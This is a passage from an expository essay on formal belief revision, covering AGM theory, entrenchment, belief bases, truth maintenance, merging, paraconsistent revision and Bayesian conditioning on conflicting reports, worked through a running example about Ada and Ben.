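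Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, gave an equivalent account of these orderly revisions using possible worlds. The worlds that fit K are in the centre, surrounded by concentric spheres, with less plausible worlds further out. To revise by p, the agent finds the smallest sphere containing a world where p is true, and believes whatever holds in all the worlds in that sphere where p is true. To contract by p, it believes whatever holds in all the central worlds and in the nearest worlds where p is false. Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2025), in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, extended the possible-worlds approach to every logic with a classical model-theoretic semantics.

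The earlier ranking of worlds for Ada and Ben has this form. The world where N, E and L are all true is in the centre, and the next sphere adds the two worlds where N is false and L is true. If the agent instead puts the one where Ada is an engineer (E) closer to the centre than the other, it will keep both E and L when it learns ¬N.

Mukesh Dalal's method builds the spheres by counting the atomic sentences on which two worlds differ. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, presents it as an alternative to less fine-grained methods. The world that differs from the centre only on N is at distance one, and every other world where N is false is at distance two or three. An agent that uses Dalal's method and learns that N is false therefore still believes that Ada is an engineer, although it has lost its only reason for believing so.

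Entrenchment ranks sentences instead of worlds. Gärdenfors's idea was that an agent should first give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, and so should generally keep laws of nature in preference to single facts. Write p < q for "p is less entrenched than q". The ranking is transitive, and it has to respect logic. If p implies q, then q is at least as entrenched as p, since nobody can drop q and coherently keep p. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its weaker half. Sentences outside K come at the bottom, and only logical truths come at the top. The rule for contraction, when p is not a logical truth, is

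q ∈ K÷p if and only if q ∈ K and p < p∨q

Now let p be N and q be E. The agent already believes E, so E survives the removal of N exactly when N < N∨E. The agent then completes the revision by adding ¬N, which could bring E back only if N∨E had survived, because ¬N and N∨E together imply E. By the same rule, N∨E survives exactly when N < N∨(N∨E), and N∨(N∨E) is equivalent to N∨E. So the agent still believes E after the revision if and only if N is less entrenched than N∨E.

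The rule compares N with N∨E rather than with E itself because, in classical logic, N∨E means "if Ada did not study at Northfield, she is an engineer anyway", which is what the agent needs to know. N implies N∨E, so N∨E is always at least as entrenched as N. It is more entrenched if the agent has some other ground for it, such as a professional register with Ada's name in it. Without one, the two should rank equally, and the agent gives up E along with N. The agent keeps L because its evidence about Ben, perhaps a birth certificate, supports N∨L whether or not N is true.

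Entrenchment, spheres and orderly selection functions all yield the same revisions, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience. None of them supplies the ranking, and Almeida and Casals (2026) complain in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts. Gärdenfors's preference for laws is only a partial guide. In an example that Testa borrows from Gärdenfors, somebody believes that all European swans are white and that a bird caught in a trap is a swan from Sweden, then sees that the bird is black. The generalisation about swans is surely a better candidate for removal than the particular fact that Sweden is in Europe.

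### Getting beliefs back

However the agent ranks its beliefs, it never loses N→E by giving up N. The sentence N∨(N→E) is a logical truth and N is not, so N always ranks below it. The same goes for N→q, where q is any sentence in K. If the agent later changes its mind again and puts N back, these leftover conditionals restore everything it used to believe. AGM makes this a postulate for contraction, called Recovery:

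K ⊆ (K÷p)+p

Recovery often gives the right result. Someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket, and then finds it, seems to return to their original beliefs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where recovery fails. You read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend tells you that the book is a novel, so you stop believing that she had a son or a daughter, and therefore give up both more specific beliefs. Then a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. You should now believe that she had a son or a daughter, without any view on which. Under recovery, you would believe in both again, because you never gave up "if she had a son or a daughter, she had a son" or the matching conditional about a daughter.

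Recovery can restore beliefs that the new evidence doesn't support. Suppose you believe that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal, and then receive information that makes you give up both beliefs. If you later learn that George is a shoplifter, it follows that he is a criminal, and under Recovery you must again believe that he is a mass murderer.

The Recovery postulate is hard to drop. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco investigated severe withdrawal, which changes the entrenchment rule so that q survives the removal of p only if p < q. This avoids the Cleopatra counterexample, but it connects unrelated beliefs. Consider a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. The two beliefs cannot each be more entrenched than the other, so for at least one of them, giving it up means losing the other too. Finding a plausible contraction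 for belief sets that does not satisfy Recovery is still an open problem, though contraction on belief bases does not satisfy it.

The dispute matters less for revision. An agent that accepts ¬N is already committed to N→q for every q, so the problematic conditionals add nothing. They cause trouble only when an agent gives up a belief without accepting its negation and later accepts the belief again.

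### An agent that forgets everything else

Here is a much cruder way to deal with conflict. If p is consistent with K, add it. Otherwise, keep p and throw away everything else:

K\*p = K+p if ¬p ∉ K, and K\*p = Cn(p) otherwise

When this agent learns that Ada did not study at Northfield, it forgets where Ben was born and everything else it knew. Yet it satisfies all six postulates. Its new beliefs are closed under consequence, include the new information p, are consistent if p is, and do not depend on how p is worded. It also meets Inclusion and Vacuity, because it expands its beliefs whenever there is no conflict. Aravanis points out that it even satisfies the supplementary postulates, since its method amounts to putting every world outside the centre in a single sphere. Rott calls this kind of revision "amnesic". The postulates therefore do not enforce minimal change, which Aravanis describes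 as the core idea behind them.

Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, proposed a remedy. If you believe that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, and then meet Susan and change your mind about her looks, your opinion of Barbara's finances should stay the same. Parikh makes this precise by dividing up the vocabulary. A belief set splits if K = Cn(A, B), where A and B have no sentence letters in common. Parikh's axiom P states that if the new claim C uses only letters from A's part of the vocabulary, then

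K\*C = (Cn(A) \*′ C)+B

where \*′ is revision within that part. The agent revises A and leaves B alone. Since K is Cn(N∧E, L), an agent that learns ¬N must keep L. This rules out amnesia, and also the strange inference that Ben was not born in Lima.

Parikh's relevance axiom adds to AGM, because ordinary partial meet revision can violate it. *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* (Kourousias and Makinson, 2007) notes this and shows how to modify the construction. Parikh proved that some revision operation satisfies the axiom together with the six postulates, and *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019) characterised the axiom in terms of entrenchment and partial meet. The axiom can also reduce computation. AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every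 case. But if a large belief set splits into many small parts, the agent has to revise only the parts that the new claim touches.

However, Axiom P also requires the agent to go on believing that Ada is an engineer. N and N→E imply E, so K is also Cn(N, E, L), which splits into three parts with one letter each, and the axiom protects E just as firmly as L. This is hard to reconcile with Parikh's own explanation. Parikh remarks that if Barbara had made her money representing Susan, a beautiful model, the two beliefs would be connected, and a change in one could require a change in the other. But if the agent is certain of N and of E, its belief set does not record that it inferred one from the other. A belief base that lists N and N→E, but not E, does preserve that information.

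The answer also depends on which sentences count as basic. In Parikh's example, a parent believes that two children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to a movie together. It may be natural to treat "both are home or neither is" as a basic sentence. When the parent finds Uma at home, the parent still believes the children are together and concludes that Vikram is home too. Suppose the agent likewise treats N↔E as basic, in place of E. K then splits into N, N↔E and L, so on learning ¬N the agent must keep N↔E and conclude that Ada is *not* an engineer. Dalal's method of counting differences also gives opposite answers for the two choices of basic sentences. Under relevance, the agent keeps its belief about Ben with either choice, but its conclusion about Ada depends on which facts somebody has decided are independent of each other.

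### Was the agent wrong, or has the world changed?

New information can contradict an old belief because the belief was mistaken or because the world has changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, reserve "revision" for new information about a static world and use "update" for bringing a knowledge base into line with a world that has changed. Most changes to ordinary databases are updates, such as raising an employee's salary by 5%.

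Suppose you know that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. If somebody tells you that there is a book on it, you should conclude that there is no magazine, a belief change called revision. If somebody tells you instead that a book has *since* been put there, the change is called update, and you should not draw that conclusion, because the magazine may have been there all along.

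You began with two possible worlds, one with only a book on the table and one with only a magazine. Revision selects the worlds that fit the new information, which leaves only the one with the book. Update, as Konieczny explains in *Dynamics of Beliefs*, changes each world separately, by as little as the new information requires. The world with only a book stays the same, and the world with only a magazine becomes one with both. You end up certain about the book and undecided about the magazine. Revising each world on its own and pooling the results gives an update. But update violates Vacuity, the requirement to simply add new information when it is compatible with what you believe. Simply adding "There is a book on the table" to your beliefs would have wrongly ruled out the magazine.

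Katsuno and Mendelzon also suggested attaching times to sentences, so that the agent can add a later fact and keep the earlier one. Without times, an agent may not know which operation to use. If it believes that Ada is enrolled at Northfield and then hears that she is not, she may have graduated, or she may never have been a student there. The agent has a reason to doubt that she is an engineer only in the second case.

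## What if the stored beliefs already conflict, or the new claim is the wrong one?

AGM revision assumes that the agent's beliefs are consistent before a new claim arrives, and that the agent should accept the new claim. A database that collects claims from many sources will often violate both assumptions.

Suppose one agent holds N, ¬N and L, and another holds N, L and ¬L. The first contradicts itself about Ada and the second about Ben, so they should make different repairs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that classical logic allows only one inconsistent belief set, so both agents have the same one. An agent can still apply the AGM formulas to this set, and contraction will produce a consistent result. That result cannot depend on what the agent used to believe, though, because nothing in the set distinguishes its old beliefs from the sentences that explosion added.

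### The same beliefs on different grounds

As belief bases, {N, ¬N, L} and {N, L, ¬L} remain different, so each agent can still tell what needs repair.

Bases also carry extra information when there is no conflict. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a proposal to subsidise the steel industry, and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it, and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Abe and Bob have the same belief set. Then both learn the party will not support it. Abe still believes Ms Smith will vote for it, while Bob now believes she won't.

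AGM can reproduce this if Abe and Bob are given different selection functions. But then the difference between them lies outside their beliefs, and whoever chooses the selection functions must already know what each belief is based on.

The Ada example now comes out as it should. Let the base be {N, N→E, L}, which implies E but does not contain it. If the agent learns ¬N, it first has to contract by N. The largest subset that does not imply N is {N→E, L}, so there is only one remainder, where the belief set had four, and the agent needs no selection function. Adding ¬N gives

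{¬N, N→E, L}

E no longer follows because N was its only support, so nobody had to delete it separately. L is still there. Dalal's method and Parikh's axiom both kept E in this case. E would have survived here too if the base had also listed it separately, on the authority of a professional register.

Bases also give the right result in the Cleopatra example, where Recovery should fail. If the base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", giving up "she had a son or a daughter" removes both, and adding the weaker sentence back later restores only that sentence.

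This approach has the same drawback as Rescher and Manor's method. If a clerk has entered N and L as the single sentence N∧L, the agent loses Ben's birthplace along with Ada's education.

### Finding and removing a conflict

Suppose a base contains both reports about Northfield, and a third source adds that Ada is not an engineer:

B = {N, ¬N, N→E, ¬E, L}

Consolidation makes such a base consistent by removing some of its members. One way to do it uses kernels. A p-kernel is a minimal subset of the base that implies p, so if you take away any member, the rest no longer imply p. Kernel contraction by p removes at least one member of every p-kernel, and an incision function chooses which. To consolidate B, the agent contracts by ⊥, a symbol that stands for a contradiction:

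B! = B÷⊥

B has two ⊥-kernels, {N, ¬N} and {N, N→E, ¬E}. L is in neither, so it is safe. N is in both, so removing it is enough to make the base consistent. An agent that wants to keep N has to remove ¬N and either N→E or ¬E.

Partial meet contraction also works on bases, and every partial meet contraction on a base is a kernel contraction. The reverse is not true, because an incision function can remove more than necessary. It might choose N from the first kernel and ¬E from the second, although removing N alone would break both. Partial meet contraction cannot produce this result because it starts from subsets that are as large as consistency allows.

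Kernels narrow down which claims might be false, but they don't identify which ones are. Removing N resolves the conflict with the fewest deletions, which is some reason to suspect it, but that would be a poor reason if N came from the university's own records and the other claims came from gossip.

Because a base can be inconsistent without losing its structure, an agent can also revise in a different order. Write +′ for adding a sentence to a base without closing it under consequence:

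- Internal revision removes first: A\*p = (A÷¬p) +′ p
- External revision adds first: A\*p = (A +′ p) ÷ ¬p

Partway through internal revision, the agent believes neither p nor ¬p, while partway through external revision it believes both. When the agent with {N, N→E, L} learns ¬N, both methods produce {¬N, N→E, L}. In other cases the results can differ, because an agent that revises externally chooses what to drop from a base that already includes the new claim. External revision is also closer to how most databases work, since they store a record first and check it later.

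### Recording the reasons

Programmers had a practical method for this before AGM. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that works alongside a reasoning program and records the reasons for each of that program's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts these systems among the origins of belief revision as a field.

When the reasoning program infers E from N and N→E, it passes E to the truth maintenance system with this justification. The system labels every belief "in" (currently held) or "out" (not currently held). A belief is in if at least one of its justifications holds, and a justification holds only if all the beliefs it cites as support are in. Two beliefs supported only by each other are out.

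If the agent withdraws N, the system follows the recorded links from N, finds that E's only justification has failed, and labels E "out". It never examines L, because no link leads from N to L. If E had a second justification from a professional register, it would stay "in". The system keeps its record of E, so it can relabel E without repeating the inference if the agent restores N.

A justification can also require certain beliefs to be out. The system might believe "Ada may practise as an engineer" because she has a licence and "Ada's licence has been revoked" is out. If the system then learns that her licence has been revoked, it stops believing that she may practise. Adding one belief can therefore remove another, even when the two do not logically contradict each other.

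When a contradiction appears, the system traces its justifications back to the assumptions behind it, withdraws one of them, and records that the combination is contradictory. In B, it would trace the contradiction between E and ¬E back to N, N→E and ¬E, the members of the second kernel.

A truth maintenance system uses only the justifications it has received. If the reasoning program derives E from N but doesn't pass on that justification, the system will keep E after N is retracted. A belief base avoids this problem because it determines what follows by logic, but that can take far more computation. Almeida and Casals judge that the early systems were feasible in practice but lacked a systematic theory of what makes a change of belief rational. They argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to provide one for working programs.

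### When the new claim should lose

All the revisions so far accept the new claim. But if every report describes an unchanging world, there is no reason to favour the last one to arrive. Konieczny credits this argument to James Delgrande, Didier Dubois and Jérôme Lang, and adds that several papers on repeated revision fail to distinguish more recent information from more reliable information. For example, a program that reads web pages in alphabetical order should not favour a page's claims because it read that page last.

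Semi-revision puts the new claim on the same footing as the old beliefs. The agent adds the claim to its base and then consolidates:

A?p = (A +′ p)!

External revision contracts by ¬p, which guarantees that p stays, whereas semi-revision contracts by ⊥ and can remove p itself. If an agent with the base {N, N→E, L} hears ¬N, the only conflict is {N, ¬N}. Dropping N gives the same result as ordinary revision, and dropping ¬N restores the original base.

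This construction doesn't work for belief sets, because adding ¬N would cause an explosion. An agent with a belief set has to decide whether to accept the claim before adding it. There are several ways to make the decision:

- In David Makinson's screened revision, the agent has a set of core beliefs that it will not give up. It accepts a claim only if the claim is consistent with them, and it must keep them all when it makes room.
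- In credibility-limited revision, there is a set C of credible sentences. If p is in C, the agent revises by p as usual. Otherwise its beliefs stay the same.
- In selective revision, the agent can accept part of a claim. Told that Ada did not study at Northfield and that Ben was not born in Lima, it might accept only the half about Ada.

These methods reject claims that ordinary revision would have to accept, but someone has to specify the core beliefs or the set C in advance. They also give no weight to a rejected claim. If fifty independent sources report ¬N, one after another, and ¬N is not in C, the agent will reject every report, even though together they would be strong evidence. Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez have proposed "improvement" operators that avoid this. A report of ¬N moves some of the worlds where ¬N is true up the plausibility ranking, without necessarily making the agent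 believe ¬N. Further reports can then lead the agent to believe it.

### Combining several sources

If the reports are all available at once and equally reliable, the agent can merge them instead of processing them in sequence. For example, it might merge two reports of N with one of ¬N. A common method measures the distance from each possible world to each report by counting how many atomic sentences would have to change truth value in that world to make the report true. It then picks the world with the smallest overall distance from the reports.

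| World | Distance from first report (N) | From second report (N) | From third report (¬N) | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada studied at Northfield | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ada did not | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Minimising the sum yields N. Minimising the largest distance produces a tie, so the agent has no view.

The sum counts each report as a vote, which makes sense if the sources are independent. If the second source copied from the first, the two should count as one report, leaving one on each side. The largest distance ignores how many sources support each claim, so a single dissenting report would tie with a thousand reports of N. That may suit a compromise between people who all have to live with the outcome, but it is an odd way to settle a factual question such as where Ada studied.

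Konieczny sets out postulates for merging that help to separate the two methods. One is fairness, which forbids the agent from favouring either source when merging two. Two others together require that, if the results for two groups of sources are compatible, the result for all the sources must be exactly what those two results jointly imply. If the first source forms one group and the other two form a second, the first group's result is N. The second group is tied, so its result is compatible with N, and the result for all three should be N. Minimising the sum of the distances satisfies this requirement, but minimising the largest distance does not.

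Scoring whole worlds also avoids a problem with voting on each sentence separately. Imagine three sources, each of them consistent:

| Source | N | N→E | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | True | True | True |
| Second | True | False | False |
| Third | False | True | False |

Majorities support N, N→E and ¬E, which cannot all be true. Merging always selects possible worlds, so it cannot produce a contradiction. With N and E as the atomic sentences, the second source's world has the smallest sum of distances (2, against 3 or 4 for the others), so the merged beliefs are N and ¬E, which make N→E false.

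If the agent knows for certain that Northfield trains only engineers, it can impose N→E as an integrity constraint, a condition that the result must satisfy. This rules out the second source's world and leaves the other two sources' worlds tied, so the agent concludes only that either Ada studied at Northfield and is an engineer, or neither is true. Revision is a special case of merging in which the old beliefs are the only source and the new claim is the constraint.

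### Letting the contradiction stand

In classical logic, an inconsistent belief base implies every sentence, so an agent has to make it consistent before drawing any conclusions. Paraconsistent belief revision removes this need by using a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a theory of revision needs to work on inconsistent beliefs because it may be rational to hold them, as in the preface paradox.

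In *The AGM Theory and Inconsistent Belief Change*, Tanaka (2005) also objects that belief bases isolate consistent groups of beliefs and so cannot help when a single belief is inconsistent, such as "This sentence is false", understood as both true and false. This objection will persuade only people who accept that a sentence can be both. Belief bases work well for conflicts like the one about Ada.

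Much of AGM still applies when the stored beliefs conflict. *Realistic Belief Revision* (Restall and Slaney, 1995) shows that the standard representation theorems still hold, and that an agent can revise an inconsistent set of beliefs gradually. *On Paraconsistent Belief Revision in LP* (Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez) adapts the revision postulates to Priest's three-valued logic.

But Tanaka also found a difficulty by rebuilding Grove's spheres with the worlds of several paraconsistent logics. Suppose an agent believes N and learns ¬N. Under Grove's method, it looks for the nearest worlds where ¬N is true. In classical logic, the centre contains no such worlds, because ¬N is false in every central world, so the agent has to move outwards and give something up. In a paraconsistent logic, the centre can include worlds where N is both true and false, and these count as the nearest ¬N-worlds.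 The agent then stays in the centre and believes both N and ¬N without giving anything up, which makes revision the same operation as expansion.

Tanaka proved that this always happens in relevant logics and in the weakest of da Costa's systems. In da Costa's stronger systems, such as C1, it happens unless the agent's beliefs imply that the sentence in question is consistent.

Some critics conclude that an agent that can tolerate contradictions has no reason to revise. Priest raised this challenge by asking why we should not "simply add the belief to our belief-set, and leave it at that". In AGM, the agent gives up beliefs to avoid explosion, and a paraconsistent logic removes that reason. Priest still allows that people should sometimes drop a belief. He treats consistency as one virtue of a set of beliefs, along with simplicity (in the sense of not being ad hoc), explanatory power and fruitfulness,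 and an inconsistent set may score well overall.

Girard and Tanaka (2016), in *Paraconsistent Dynamics*, argue that an agent may reasonably accept both N and ¬N while the evidence is balanced, but should choose between them once strong evidence arrives. They define two operations on worlds ranked by plausibility, in which each sentence is true only, false only, or both, as in the logic LP. Radical revision by N deletes every world where N is false only. Moderate revision keeps all the worlds but ranks those where N is true only or both above the rest.

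Here is one of their examples, with Ada substituted for their letters. In the most plausible world, N and E are both false, so the agent believes ¬N and ¬E. Two other worlds are equally plausible, but less so than the first. In one, N and E are each true only. In the other, N is both true and false, and E is true only. Moderate revision by N makes these two worlds the most plausible, so the agent now believes N and E. It has given up ¬N and ¬E, which it could never do through expansion.

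This shows that revision and expansion can differ, but it does not give Girard and Tanaka everything they want. Suppose N is both true and false in the agent's single most plausible world, so the agent believes both N and ¬N. If the agent then receives decisive evidence for N and revises by N, neither operation deletes or demotes this world, because N is true there, and so the agent still believes ¬N.

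*AGM-Like Paraconsistent Belief Change* (Testa, Coniglio and Ribeiro, 2017) defines a revision that resolves the conflict. It uses the Levi identity, as AGM does, so an agent revising by N first removes ¬N and then adds N. If the agent believed ¬N, expansion would leave it with both N and ¬N, while this revision leaves it with only N. The paper's logics contain classical logic and have an explosive negation ∼ as well as the paraconsistent ¬. An agent can therefore remove only ∼N before adding N, which prevents an explosion but may leave ¬N in place. Both options satisfy precise postulates, so the formal theory allows an agent either to resolve the contradiction or to keep it.

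Their approach also allows belief sets to support some operations that previously required belief bases. Fermé and Wassermann (2018) note that earlier work had dealt with expansion into inconsistency only for belief bases. In the new systems, an agent can add N to a belief set that contains ¬N, inspect the result, and then remove ¬N. In semi-revision, it can remove either one. Consolidation removes enough beliefs to eliminate every contradiction.

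In one of the two systems, an agent that believes ∘N, where ∘ is a mark from the logics of formal inconsistency, cannot give up N. This resembles a core belief in screened revision, but it is riskier. Screened revision would reject ¬N, whereas the revision formula here still adds it. In logics where marking a sentence also marks its negation, the agent then holds ∘N, N and ¬N, which together imply everything. *A Logic for Paraconsistent Belief Revision based on Epistemic Entrenchment* (Coniglio, Figallo and Testa, 2024) adds entrenchment to these systems, which allows finer distinctions than a mark that is either present or absent.

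These logics have drawbacks. Two sentences can be logically equivalent while their negations are not, so revising by one may give a different result from revising by the other. AGM's Extensionality postulate therefore holds only in a weaker form, which also requires the negations to be equivalent. And a paraconsistent belief set that contains N and N→E still contains E as a belief in its own right, at least if the conditional obeys modus ponens. When N is removed, the selection function again determines whether E goes too, whereas a belief base drops E automatically if nothing else in it implies E.

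In answer to Priest's challenge, explosion is not the only reason to revise. Ada either studied at Northfield or did not, so an agent that keeps both N and ¬N must have a false belief, and it cannot use either of them to decide whether to hire her. If the university's records settle the question, the agent should drop the claim they refute. In the preface paradox, by contrast, the author has no idea which claim is false. If exactly one of the book's 300 claims is false, deleting one at random will remove a true claim 299 times out of 300.

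## Can degrees of belief do the job instead?

A reasoner with credences can adjust its confidence in N as evidence comes in, without deleting anything. The standard way to do this is conditioning. After learning B, the reasoner's new credence in A is

P(A | B) = P(A ∧ B) / P(B)

This breaks down if B is the contradiction N∧¬N. No possible world makes N∧¬N true, so its probability is 0, and the formula gives 0/0 for every A. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction (explosion), but conditioning on one leaves every probability undefined. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets P(A | B) to 1 whenever P(B) is 0, mainly for convenience, and offers explosion as an optional justification. But then "Ben was born in Lima" and its negation both get probability 1, which is the original problem.

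### Conditioning on what the sources said

Bayesians avoid the difficulty by describing more carefully what the reasoner has learned. It has learned two compatible facts, that one source said N and that another said ¬N, rather than N and ¬N themselves.

Suppose the reasoner starts with a credence of 0.5 in N. A source with a reliability of 0.9 reports N, and an independent source with a reliability of 0.6 reports ¬N. A source's reliability is the probability that it reports the truth, which is the same whether N is true or false.

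- If N is true, the first source is right and the second is wrong. The probability of these reports is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.
- If N is false, the first source is wrong and the second is right. The probability is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

The two cases were equally likely at the start, so the credence in N is now 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) = 6/7, or about 0.86. Equivalently, the first report multiplies the odds on N by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the second multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, which moves them from even to 6 to 1.

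The disagreement should also lower the reasoner's trust in both reports, since one of them must be wrong. The probability that the first source is wrong rises from 0.1 to 0.14, and the probability that the second is wrong rises from 0.4 to 0.86.

The effects of further reports add up, unlike in credibility-limited revision. If five independent sources with a reliability of 0.6 all report ¬N, they don't quite outweigh the one good source, and the credence in N is still 0.54. A sixth such report lowers it to 0.44.

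Kido and Okamoto (2020), in *Bayes Meets Entailment and Prediction*, turn this idea into a general account of inference. They give every sentence the same probability μ of matching the facts. If μ is 1, conditioning on both N and ¬N gives 0/0, as before. If μ is even slightly less than 1, the factor μ(1−μ) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Every credence then stays where it was before the two reports, as it should when two equally reliable sources contradict each other.

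They then let μ approach 1. In the limit, the reasoner considers only the worlds that make as many premises true as possible. Take the premises N, ¬N, N→E and L, and suppose all eight worlds were equally likely to begin with. Three worlds make three of the four premises true, and L holds in all of them. The reasoner is therefore certain that Ben was born in Lima, and has a credence of 1/3 in N and 2/3 in E. Because the worlds started out equally likely, N→E lowers the credence in N below 1/2 by excluding any world where Ada studied at Northfield and is not an engineer. If ¬E is added as a fifth premise, only one world makes the most premises true, and N is false in it. Removing N was also the repair with the fewest deletions for the corresponding belief base.

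### When sources copy one another

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the sources are independent given the truth about N. That is, if we already know whether Ada studied at Northfield, learning that one source is mistaken must not change the probability that another is. Kido and Okamoto similarly assume that the truth values of sentences are independent given the state of the world.

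Copying violates the independence assumption. Suppose the six weak sources are websites, and five of them copied the first. A copy would repeat ¬N whether or not ¬N is true, so it should leave the odds unchanged. The credence in N should stay at 6/7, but a reasoner that treats the websites as independent lowers it to 0.44 and so comes to favor ¬N because of a single weak report.

Partial copying has an intermediate effect. Suppose the second website copies the first half the time and otherwise does its own research. If the first said ¬N, the second will also say ¬N with probability 0.8 if ¬N is true and 0.7 if it is false. The second report then shifts the odds by a factor of 8/7 instead of 3/2. To calculate this, the reasoner has to know who relies on whom, which websites seldom disclose. Even sources that never read one another can share an error, for example when two biographers use the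 same faulty register.

### Counting observations

A reasoner may have many reports and no reliability figures. It can then count them. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, use a counting rule as the standard against which they judge edits to a language model. It is a Categorical-Dirichlet model: "categorical" because exactly one of several candidates comes up in each observation, and "Dirichlet" after the probability distribution that describes the reasoner's initial uncertainty about how often each does. In their version, every candidate starts with one imaginary observation:

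credence in a candidate = (its count + 1) / (total count + number of candidates)

Suppose Ada studied at either Northfield or a rival university, Westbrook. Three sentences in the data name Northfield and one names Westbrook. The credence that she studied at Northfield is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.667. To raise the credence in Westbrook to 0.95, the reasoner needs 74 more sentences naming Westbrook, since (1 + 74 + 1) / (4 + 74 + 2) = 76/80 = 0.95.

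The change carries over to Ada's profession. Instead of the strict rule N→E, suppose that 80% of Northfield graduates and 10% of Westbrook graduates are engineers. The credence in E is an average of these two figures, weighted by the credence in each university:

- Before: 0.667 × 0.8 + 0.333 × 0.1 = 0.567
- After: 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135

In AGM, whether E survived the loss of N depended on a separate ranking of N and N∨E. With degrees of belief, the credence in E changes by a definite amount without any further decision. The reasoner still needs the two percentages. Hase and colleagues also get theirs by counting; they count the occupations of everyone in the data who attended each university.

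The starting observations matter when data are scarce. With 100 candidate universities instead of two, the same four sentences would give Northfield a credence of only 4/104, or about 0.04. The rule also counts every sentence as a separate observation, so it is as vulnerable to copying as the previous method.

A less obvious limitation is that the rule estimates how likely the *next sentence* is to name each university, rather than how likely Ada is to have studied there. With counts of 3 and 1, the rule gives N a credence of 0.75, close to the 0.69 we get by treating the sentences as independent reports with a reliability of 0.6. With counts of 3,000 and 1,000, the rule still gives 0.75, but treating the sentences as independent reports makes N practically certain. If a quarter of all sentences about Ada are wrong, 0.75 is a very good estimate of the chance that the next one will name Northfield,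 but it greatly understates how strongly the evidence supports her having studied there.

### Accepting claims that cannot all be true

People who write books cannot state their credence in every sentence, so they have to assert things outright. A simple policy, which philosophers call the Lockean thesis, is to accept a claim if one's credence in it reaches some threshold, say 0.95.

Suppose the author in the preface paradox makes 300 independent claims and has a credence of 0.99 in each. The author should accept every one. But the probability that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the author should also accept "at least one of these claims is false", which has a credence of 0.951. Together, the accepted claims are inconsistent, although each is very likely true and the credences behind them obey the laws of probability.

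The Lockean view drops the assumption that anyone who accepts two claims must also accept their conjunction, so the author has nothing to repair. Without that assumption, the accepted claims don't form a belief set, and explosion doesn't follow, because the author never combines all 301 as premises.

Giving up conjunction does little harm in arguments with few premises. The probability that a valid argument's conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that its premises are false. If five premises each have a credence of 0.99, the conclusion's probability is therefore at least 0.95, but with 100 such premises the lower bound drops to 0.

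The same arithmetic limits which inconsistencies a reasoner can accept. If some claims cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. With a threshold of 0.95, each accepted claim contributes at most 0.05, so a contradiction among accepted claims must involve at least 20 of them. N and ¬N can never both pass a threshold above 0.5, and N, N→E and ¬E can never all pass one above 2/3. The policy therefore allows contradictions that involve many claims, but the reasoner must leave out at least one claim when only two or three conflict.

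The figure of 0.37 depends on the claims being independent. If all 100 come from one archive that is either genuine or forged, they may be either all true or all false, and the whole book could then be as probable as any single claim in it.

### Keeping evidence for and against apart

A credence of 0.5 in N could mean that the reasoner has heard nothing about Ada, or that two excellent sources disagree about her. Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad (2020), in *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts*, separate these cases by assigning probabilities over Belnap and Dunn's four truth values. The reasoner considers many possible states of its information, in each of which N is true only, false only, both or neither. The probabilities of the states add up to 1 as usual, and they give four numbers for N:

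- pure belief (b), the probability that N is true only
- pure disbelief (d), the probability that N is false only
- uncertainty (u), the probability that N is neither
- conflict (c), the probability that N is both

The support for N is p(N) = b + c, and the support for ¬N is d + c. If b is 0.5, d is 0.1, u is 0.1 and c is 0.3, then N has a support of 0.8 and ¬N has 0.4, which add up to 1.2. The sum is always 1 + c − u. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) classes evidence as contradictory when the evidence for and against a claim adds up to more than 1. In the four-part scheme, though, a total of exactly 1 doesn't rule out conflict, because equal amounts of conflict (c) and uncertainty (u) cancel out.

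Klein and colleagues show that three axioms capture these probabilities: every probability lies between 0 and 1; if A implies B in Belnap–Dunn logic, then p(A) ≤ p(B); and p(A∧B) + p(A∨B) = p(A) + p(B). The axioms don't include the ordinary rule that p(A) and p(¬A) add up to 1. In the example, N∧¬N has a probability of 0.3, but it doesn't imply that Ben was born in Oslo, so the probability that he was born there can still be 0.

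The reasoner can now condition on a contradiction by keeping only the states where N is both true and false and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Conditioning on N and then on ¬N gives the same result as the reverse order. In the example, conditioning on N leaves a pure belief of 0.625 and a conflict of 0.375, and conditioning on ¬N then leaves only conflict. The reasoner's view of Ben changes only if the discarded states differed from the remaining ones about him. If the reasoner had ruled out conflicting information about Ada, so that c was 0, it would again have to divide 0 by 0.

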